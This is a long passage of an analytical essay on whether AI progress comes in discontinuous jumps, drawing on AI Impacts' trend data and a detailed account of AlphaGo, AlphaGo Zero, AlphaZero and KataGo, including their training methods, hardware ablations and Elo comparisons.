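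Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by about 0.41 degrees a year for decades, and theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. Then physicists discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors. The record passed 90 kelvin in 1987 and had reached about 125 by 1988, and it has risen by an average of 5.7 degrees a year since the jump.

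If this pattern holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it may come from how discontinuities are calculated. Suppose a measure that had been rising by one unit a year starts to rise by ten. A record set two years later represents 20 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as an 18-year discontinuity, even though there was no single leap. The faster pace also doesn't always last. Before Djoser, the tallest known structure stood 13 metres high. His pyramid reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

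### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the Elo rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The list compares programs on standard computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue, the specialized IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The ratings rose so steadily that the largest jump, four years in 2008, stands out on the chart.

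Even that jump came partly from faster hardware. The Swedish testers moved some programs to much faster computers just as a new version of the leading program, Rybka, took first place. The average program on the list gained about 120 points. Two other rating lists, whose testers had not changed their computers, also showed large rises around then, so the new Rybka must have contributed too.

The other trend comes from ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs label photographs. The best program mislabelled 28.2 per cent of the images in 2010 and about 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network whose success helped start the deep learning boom, mislabelled 16.4 per cent. On a straight-line trend, that was about four years of progress in one, which put AlexNet three years ahead. A straight line is probably the wrong shape, though, because cutting errors from 2 to 1 per cent is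 harder than cutting them from 50 to 49 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet four years ahead of the trend using the logarithm of the error rate, and six years ahead using its reciprocal.

All three figures rest on a trend of two earlier points, so they are weak evidence that AlexNet was a modest step. They also don't measure most of what made AlexNet important, which was that other researchers dropped their own methods and adopted neural networks. Chess is better evidence for smooth progress because its record is much longer. Go later provided a harder test of whether progress is smooth.

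### A wider sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by using a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. The paper covers 50 technologies, such as aviation and condoms, from a Wikipedia list of histories. After reading mainly the Wikipedia article on each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Counting possible jumps, 12 of the technologies (24 per cent) had one that seemed big.

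To compare this with AI Impacts' 32 per cent, Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives four technologies in 50, or roughly a tenth. Excluding printing, the technologies with a big jump had it an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. From this, Sempere estimated a yearly chance of about 1 per cent for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1 per cent for technologies in general.

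The last figure matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the figure depends on the guess of one third and on one person's judgement about what counts as big. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. Some disagreements are also about definitions. Sempere counts the printing press as a big jump, while AI Impacts found the earlier data on book prices too unclear to call the jump robust.

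In the comments below the post, an AI Impacts researcher explained that the 32 per cent figure covers only candidates that had passed a first check, so it should be higher than the rate for technologies in general. But a broad field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, and at least one is likely to jump even if jumps are rare. The researcher was unsure whether to treat AI as one technology or as a broad field. Sempere checked the sample and found big jumps in 24 per cent of both broad and narrow categories, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

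Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30 per cent, but described this as a rough adjustment based on forecasting experience. AI Impacts thinks any particular jump is unlikely by default, and it finds the arguments that general AI would be different uncompelling, though not decisively so.

Another reader thought the question almost useless for judging the risks of AI. With enough archival work and hindsight, this reader argued, a historian can find some measure on which almost any development was continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. European ships improved gradually, for example, but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden. Sempere replied that the sample did not rely on finding such measures, and that radar counted as a discontinuity even though engineers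 had built several successively better versions during the war. This defends the sample but doesn't address the point that a smooth trend can still take people by surprise.

The ten-year minimum creates a similar problem for AI. One participant in the discussion imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on AI over five years, when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. At the rate the computing power used for AI was then growing, this would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would therefore consider the jump too small to count, even though the project had ten thousand times the resources of its nearest rival.

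## AlphaGo and the trend in computer Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. AI Impacts found that chess programs improved smoothly for decades. In early 2015, the best Go programs still needed a large head start to beat a leading professional. That October AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional 5–0 without a head start. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. This looks like a jump in the trend, but its size depends on how fast Go programs had been improving and how much of AlphaGo's strength came from bigger computers.

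### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. Chess has about 35^80, or 10^123. No computer can check every possible game of either, so a program has to consider only the most promising moves and judge positions without playing every line to the end. Chess programmers wrote rules for judging positions, but nobody had found good enough rules for Go, where one stone can determine whether a large group is captured.

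DeepMind used neural networks for both jobs (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It first trained a "policy network", which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The training data were nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on KGS, an online Go server. At each position, training raised the probability the network gave to the move the person had chosen. The most accurate version predicted 57 per cent of the moves in games it had not been trained on.

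DeepMind then had a copy of this network play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games.

The last part was a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. When first trained on the human games, it memorized their results instead of finding patterns that applied to new games, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result. The team solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and training it on just one position from each.

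AlphaGo joined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had greatly improved Go programs since 2006. Before each move, the program runs many simulations from the current position. In each simulation it follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. A move's score is its average result so far plus a bonus, roughly proportional to

P / (1 + N)

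where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. The first gets the larger bonus at the start, but after seven tries its bonus has fallen to 0.4/8, or 0.05, and the search will turn to the second move unless the first has been getting better results.

At the new position, AlphaGo estimates who will win in two ways. The value network gives one estimate. The other comes from playing the game out to the end with a much cruder method of choosing moves, which takes 2 microseconds a move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the two estimates and uses the result to update the score of every move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

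AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a wider variety of good moves, which gives the search more to explore, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best move.

### The results

DeepMind tested AlphaGo against the leading Go programs, including the two strongest commercial ones, Crazy Stone and Zen. On a single machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. It also won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had four handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game. A larger version, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version.

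The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won all five formal games but only three of five faster, informal ones. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol four games to one, according to computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and Go programs. DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo points, the version that played Fan Hui at about 3,100, and the version that played Lee at about 3,700.

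### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Amateur Go ranks start at around 30 kyu, rise to 1 kyu, and then continue from 1 dan upwards. Each amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength.

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that about half of the gain came from faster hardware. The early progress was uneven. In a contest against strong teenage players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but was unchanged over a separate three-year period. After 2009, however, one version of Zen gained close to one rank a year on KGS.

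Programs then improved more slowly. In June 2011, a player in the forum discussion *Computers reach 5d on KGS* noted that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier. Zen reached 6 dan in 2012, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. More than three years later, the highest KGS rank that Silver and colleagues list for either Zen or Crazy Stone is still 6 dan.

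Games against professionals show the same slowdown. The table lists the smallest handicap with which any program other than AlphaGo had beaten a professional by various dates, based on computer-go.info's records.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
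| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 |
| June 2016 | Zen | Yoko Takemiya, 6 dan | 2 |

Results from CWI, a Dutch research institute, show little change in between. In both 2013 and 2014, Crazy Stone beat a top professional with four handicap stones, while Zen lost with four. Crazy Stone tried with three in 2015 and lost.

Neural networks had begun to change computer Go before AlphaGo. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, reported a network that predicted 41 to 44 per cent of expert moves. The same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported one that predicted 55 per cent. Without any search, their network played as well as a strong program that simulated two million positions per move.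 Several of these researchers went on to build AlphaGo, and they had published their work on move prediction ten months before its match with Fan Hui.

Facebook had a similar project. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network that reached 3 dan on KGS without search. With Monte Carlo tree search, the program reached 5 dan, and it came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. An experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks was briefly around 7 dan that month. So other programs were starting to improve quickly again, though none was close to AlphaGo.

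### How many years ahead?

Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 Elo points and the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,140, a gap of 1,211. They estimate that one amateur rank on KGS is worth about 230 points. That makes AlphaGo

1,211 ÷ 230 = 5.3 stones

stronger. At one stone a year, this is 5.3 years of progress. The version of Crazy Stone in the test was from 2015, so less than a year had passed, which leaves AlphaGo about five years ahead of the trend.

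Crazy Stone lost 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine AlphaGo even with four handicap stones, which were worth three free moves under the rules of DeepMind's tournament. This suggests that AlphaGo was about four stones stronger, and the two programs' ratings also differ by about four stones.

The rate of earlier progress is much less certain. Between mid-2011 and 2015, the best established KGS rank rose only from 5 to 6 dan, or about a quarter of a stone a year. At that pace, AlphaGo's lead would have taken around 20 years to build. But we could also treat those years as a delay in a faster trend. Zen was already 6 dan in 2012, and a program that improved from there by one stone a year would have been more than three stones stronger by late 2015. AlphaGo would then be only about two years ahead. This approach is closer to AI Impacts' method.

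| Starting point and rate | Ahead in October 2015 | Ahead in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Zen in 2012, one stone a year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Crazy Stone in 2015, one stone a year | 5 years | 7 years |
| Crazy Stone in 2015, a quarter of a stone a year | 20 years | 30 years |

The March figures use DeepMind's approximate ratings, which put the version that beat Lee 1,800 points, or nearly eight stones, above Crazy Stone. The jump exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year minimum only at the slowest rate, which depends on a change of a single rank over four years and so is weak evidence for a break from an established trend. A more reasonable estimate is that the program that beat Lee was four to seven years ahead of the trend. Its lead over rivals was still very large. Even at 1,211 points behind, Crazy Stone would be expected to win only about one game in a thousand.

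Comparing programs through their games with people gives a smaller jump. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan, and a four-stone handicap as worth 3.5 stones. On this scale, programs had shown a strength of 5.5 dan by March 2012, and beating Lee in March 2016 required about 9 dan. That is a gain of 3.5 stones in four years, or slightly less than one a year, so the jump disappears. However, a win shows only that a program is at least as strong as its opponent, and AlphaGo may have been much stronger than 9 dan.

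The two approaches also give different estimates of how strong programs were before AlphaGo. DeepMind's ratings put Crazy Stone more than four stones below Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional. The handicap games suggest that the best programs were only about one stone below him. The British Go Association points out that professionals may not have tried their hardest in exhibition games, which would make the programs look stronger than they were.

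Mixing rating scales could make AlphaGo's jump look much bigger than it was. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s onwards. They used European ratings, on which one rank is worth about 100 points, so their figure is close to Grace's one stone a year. AlphaGo's 1,211-point gain is on a scale where one rank is worth about 230 points, so dividing it by 84 would wrongly put AlphaGo 14 years ahead of the trend. Their average also includes AlphaGo's successors, so it doesn't measure only the earlier trend.

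### Hardware, algorithms, data and people

The day before the first game against Lee, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people were overestimating the size of the advance because they had not accounted for AlphaGo's hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. Brundage thought it was misleading to compare the two as if they represented the same state of the art.

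DeepMind had measured the effect of hardware by running the same program on different machines.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points, or one stone, above Crazy Stone. Brundage thought the newest version of Zen might have been just as strong. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by nearly 1,000 points, from amateur to professional level.

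However, more than half of that gain came from adding a second GPU. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, or three and a half stones. Going from 2 to 280 GPUs, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 430 points. So most of AlphaGo's advantage did not come from the huge cluster, though the program needed more than one GPU to work well. Brundage's comparison is right about the smallest version but misleading about the others.

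Facebook's program also had plenty of hardware. It used 44 GPUs to reach 5 dan on KGS, and 64 in the January tournament. AlphaGo with 64 GPUs was about 1,000 points above Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo used many more CPUs, but it is strong evidence that GPUs alone could not produce AlphaGo's strength.

DeepMind also ran ablations, removing one part of the program at a time. These make it possible to divide the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo into steps.

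| Program | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | – |
| AlphaGo without the value network, one machine | 2416 | 487 |
| Full AlphaGo, one machine | 2890 | 474 |
| Full AlphaGo, 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3140 | 250 |

No single change produced the whole jump. The first step adds about two stones and combines the policy network with other changes to the search and eight added GPUs. The value network adds another two stones, and the larger cluster adds one.

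These shares depend on the order in which we add the parts. Removing the policy network from the full program lowers its rating by 813 points, removing the games played to the end lowers it by 713, and removing the value network lowers it by 474. These losses add up to 2,000 points, more than twice the single machine's lead over Crazy Stone. The parts were worth much more together than separately, like the inventions in a product that needs several patents. AlphaGo is therefore evidence that one team can gain a lot by combining several ideas, but poor evidence that one insight can do so by itself.

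Human game records don't explain the difference either. Brundage suggested that DeepMind's large set of KGS games might have helped. But Tian and Zhu had a public collection of about 170,000 KGS games, and their network predicted 57 per cent of human moves, at least as many as AlphaGo's did. They lacked a value network and the millions of self-play games needed to train it.

Producing that extra data took a lot of computing, so data and hardware are hard to separate. DeepMind trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about four weeks in total, while Tian and Zhu used four GPUs for around two weeks. DeepMind therefore used about 25 times as much GPU time, not counting the computing needed to generate 30 million games.

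DeepMind also had more people. Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 worked on AlphaGo, including experts in both Go and computer Go, while one or two people built Facebook's program. Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups made most Go programs. Nobody ran an experiment to measure how much a larger team contributes, but a sudden increase in effort should speed up progress even if the research hasn't become easier.

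Thompson and colleagues estimate that computing power explains 49 per cent of the variation in strength over the longer history of Go programs, compared with 88 per cent for chess programs. They also estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue did in chess. Yet Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had in chess. It used its computing power to choose and judge positions well instead of checking as many as possible.

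Rival programs improved quickly after DeepMind published its methods in January 2016. Late that year, the program Zen played Chikun Cho, a former world number one, without a handicap and won one game out of three. It ran on a single computer costing $15,000, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. AlphaGo had given DeepMind a large lead, but other teams could soon approach the level it had shown in October 2015.

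### What people had expected

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who created the Go program Crazy Stone, had given that estimate in *Wired* in 2014. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut had said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

But Coulom's view was not a consensus. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, and had heard a much shorter forecast from Michael Bowling, who had led work that essentially solved a form of poker. In early 2015, Bowling said superhuman Go was at most five years away. Around the same time, game AI experts at a gathering generally agreed that a company such as Google could speed up progress if it made a serious effort.

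In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, one year after the predicted date. The prediction fits Grace's figures, since a program at 5 dan in 2011 that gained one stone a year would reach 9 dan in 2015.

This is a good result for trend extrapolation, but luck probably helped. If Yamashita had repeated the exercise in 2014, the recent slowdown would have led to a later date. Another extrapolation gave a date that was much too late. Hearn's mailing-list post *How long until a computer beats a pro*, written before AlphaGo, estimated 32 years by assuming that the Monte Carlo method would not improve. Hearn's intuition was that ten years was more reasonable, but Hearn thought better algorithms might cut the 32-year estimate by only about a decade.

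The forecasts differed mainly over whether somebody would find a better method or spend much more on the problem. Forecasters could not answer either question from the past performance of Go programs. Even experts on these programs had little reason to predict AlphaGo if they expected new programs to keep coming from one or two people with ordinary computers.

### The narrow range of human skill

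Even steady progress would have looked sudden to people who followed only the big matches. By computer-go.info's conversion, the weakest professionals equal a 6⅓ dan amateur and the strongest a 9 dan amateur, so the professional range is less than three stones wide. A program that gained one stone a year would take less than three years to go from losing to every professional to beating the best of them.

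Programs took much longer to reach that range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they had reached human beginner level by 1987 and passed the best players in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. That is at least 30 years. People usually asked whether a computer could beat a professional, and for most of that time programs were still moving up through the amateur ranks, which made little difference to the answer.

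Fan Hui's modest ranking among professionals also made the next match, against Lee, look like a bigger test than it was. A 2016 forum post, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, listed Fan Hui as 539th in the world, with a rating of 2,984. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500. The gap is a little over two stones, which a Go program would normally take about two years to close.

AlphaGo closed the gap in five months, so the narrow range of human skill explains only part of the surprise. DeepMind was improving the program several times faster than the old trend. Brundage expected some of this because the match with Lee would allow AlphaGo much more time per move. He extrapolated from the relationship between hardware and rating, and calculated that extra computing alone might bring the October program close to Lee's level.

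The same reasoning suggests that the jump could have been larger. Brundage argued that if DeepMind had begun the project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one step. But that would have required everyone else to ignore neural networks in the meantime, and at least two other teams had already put them into Go programs by 2015.

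## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the programs that followed

In October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without any human games. It began by playing at random, and three days later it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that divide this gain into parts, although it looks like an enormous jump from a single idea. Later programs show how long DeepMind's lead lasted.

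### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, while the 2016 program had two. Its input is 17 grids the size of the board. Eight mark the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one shows whose turn it is. The network outputs a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Its initial settings are random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

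Training repeats the same loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, which take about 0.4 seconds. It chooses which moves to explore much as the 2016 program did, but it judges each new position with the network alone and never plays the game out to the end.
2. The program records how often the search tried each move. These proportions become the target for the network's move probabilities.
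3. When the game ends, the program labels every position +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. This label is the target for the network's value.
4. Training adjusts the network towards both targets, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it replaces the old one and generates the next games.

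For each position, training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the network's value, v. The second is large when the network gives a low probability, p, to moves that made up a large share, π, of the search's tries. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small so that the network doesn't memorize games.

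Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but simulations that start with this move keep reaching good positions. The search might then use 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. Training raises the network's probability for the move from 10 per cent towards 50, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

The loop works only if the network plays better with search than without it. In the final program, search adds 2,130 Elo points. The network alone is rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and with search it is rated 5,185.

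In the 2016 program, self-play improved the policy network using only the winner of each game, without any search. For AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself, and repeated the process several times. Silver and colleagues describe this as an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

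### Three days of training

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. McAllester (2020), in the lecture *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that this took about eight years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running about a thousand searches at once. The short training time reflects the hardware as well as the quality of the method. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and produced 29 million games, which a person playing ten games a day would need about 8,000 years to play.

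AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, though DeepMind had trained the older program over several months. In their match, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Brundage's objection about AlphaGo's hardware therefore does not apply to this match, although AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of hardware for training.

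The 100–0 score gives only a lower limit on the gap. If the gap had been 600 Elo points, AlphaGo Zero would have won all 100 games only about 4 per cent of the time, so the gap was probably larger. The 40-day version's match against AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program, is more informative. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, which implies a gap of about 360 points.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves from the KGS games it had used in 2016. This version played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games was still better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54 per cent correct, compared with 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training.

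### Where the strength came from

DeepMind rated its versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds a move.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Hardware for playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | – | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 4 TPUs |

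The largest gain came with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master had the same network design, training algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it learned from human games before it began self-play and used hand-designed features. So learning without human knowledge, AlphaGo Zero's most famous characteristic, came with the smallest of the three gains. Most of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee came from changes Master already had.

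To measure the effect of the network's design, DeepMind trained four versions of the network on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two used AlphaGo Lee's older design, and two used a residual design, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, making very deep networks easier to train. Within each pair, one version used separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions, and the other used a single network for both.

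The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A 600-point advantage means winning about 97 per cent of games. Combining the networks saved computation, but Silver and colleagues think it helped mainly because the combined network had to learn a representation of the position that was useful for both tasks.

Together these two changes add about 1,200 points, most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. However, in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited the algorithmic change with making the system much more powerful. The ablations can't test this, because all four networks learned from games that the new training loop had already produced. They show how much a better network gains from good data, but not whether AlphaGo Lee's networks could have generated such data.

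The residual design came from image recognition, and another researcher applied it to Go at about the same time as DeepMind. That researcher's program reached only amateur dan level. Its network chose moves but did not estimate who was winning, and it learned only from human games. As with the 2016 program, the parts were worth much more together than separately.

These gains also put AlphaGo further above the earlier trend. If one stone is worth 230 points, as DeepMind estimated for amateur ranks, AlphaGo Zero was 6.3 stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. At the old rate of one stone a year, that progress would have taken 6.3 years, but it took about 1.6. AlphaGo Lee was already four to seven years ahead of the trend, so AlphaGo Zero was roughly 9 to 12 years ahead. That is around the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity, but the progress came in several steps over two years.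 AI Impacts would probably treat the later steps as a faster trend.

The estimate is also uncertain because nobody knows how much a stone is worth at this level. Ratings from games between related programs can be too high, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculations. But no person has played AlphaGo Zero in a rated match.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

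Seven weeks after announcing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) call the new program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned each game separately, with the same settings except for a small adjustment for the number of legal moves.

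AlphaZero was simpler than AlphaGo Zero in some ways. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from eight versions of each position. AlphaZero didn't use these extra versions, because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry. It also trained one network continuously instead of testing each new version against the best so far.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee after eight. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games, so the four hours of chess training would have taken more than two years on a single chip. The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches at one minute per move.

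| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days) | 60 | – | 40 | 70 |

The opponent in Go was the three-day version, not the much stronger one that DeepMind had trained for 40 days.

Many people thought AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish was unfair. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post, describes the main complaints. Stockfish had to spend a minute on every move, however obvious, and played without its usual library of openings or its tables of perfect endgame play. Its 64 processor threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluations, which critics said made its deeper searches less accurate. DeepMind had also released only ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins. One reader replied that it wasn't clear from the paper that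 the minute was fixed or the opening library missing, but agreed that the memory was too small.

DeepMind played a longer match against Stockfish for the version of the paper published in *Science* in December 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the original estimate. That margin was small for a method that had transformed Go.

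The old programs' strength probably explains much of this difference. After decades of refinement, chess programs were already far better than any person. In Go, programmers had no good rules for judging positions, so a method that learned to judge them had much more to add. Chess also has a lower ceiling, because good players can often force a draw. The best chess programs were already rated above 3,200, and the post estimates that even perfect play would reach only about 3,500 or 3,600, though many people consider this estimate too low. So the size of a jump depends on the field as well as the idea.

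AlphaZero is evidence that some ideas are useful well beyond the problem that produced them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. But its three games, chess, shogi and Go, all have exact rules and a clear result, so a computer can play unlimited practice games and score them without human help.

### How much less computation AlphaZero needed

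A program can also improve by reaching the same strength with less computation. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero, one year after AlphaGo Zero, needed an eighth of the computation to reach the same level. The same analysis found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images had halved every 16 months since 2012. At that rate, an eightfold saving would take four years.

The comparison is only rough. OpenAI had very few measurements for Go, so nobody knows how fast efficiency in Go had been improving before. The one-year interval also ends at the *Science* paper, although DeepMind first described AlphaZero seven weeks after AlphaGo Zero. The jump, measured in years of progress, would be larger with the earlier date.

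OpenAI counted only the final training run, not the experiments needed to design it. It also warned that efficiency gains miss much of the progress in doing something for the first time. Before AlphaGo Zero, known methods could not have produced a program as strong with any feasible amount of computation. The eightfold figure does not count the advance that made such a program possible, even at great expense.

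### How large were the individual steps?

The best data on the size of separate improvements come from David Wu, who wrote leading programs for two games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that learns as AlphaZero does but with much less computation. Wu removed one improvement at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and measured how much longer it would take to reach the same strength.

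| Improvement | Elo lost without it | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Combining information from the whole board | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on only some moves | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Trying unlikely moves, then leaving failures out of the target | 53 | 1.25 times |

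The improvement at the top of the table addresses a weakness in AlphaGo Zero's training. If a program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. A network that also predicts who will own each point gets a separate correction for that corner.

KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. A longer search gives the network a better target for its move probabilities, but each game provides only one result for training its value estimate, however long the searches take. Searching quickly on most moves lets KataGo finish more games with the same computation. It trains only on the deeply searched moves.

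No single improvement doubled KataGo's efficiency, but multiplying the six factors gives about 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, the largest accounts for 23 per cent of that gain and the smallest for 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent each if all six were equal. The gains are spread much more evenly than the value of patents. But the list includes only techniques that Wu thought worth testing separately, and some entries combine several changes. A complete list would include many smaller steps.

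The full gain was also much larger than 9.1. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaGo Zero, with about 50 times less computation. Wu suspects that the two-day tests understated the improvements, since several were becoming more useful as training went on. Better engineering probably explains some of the rest. So we don't know whether the remaining factor of about five came from one large difference or many small ones.

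Techniques that save computation in one game may not save it in another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more long games of Go and searching more chess positions may require different ways of dividing the work.

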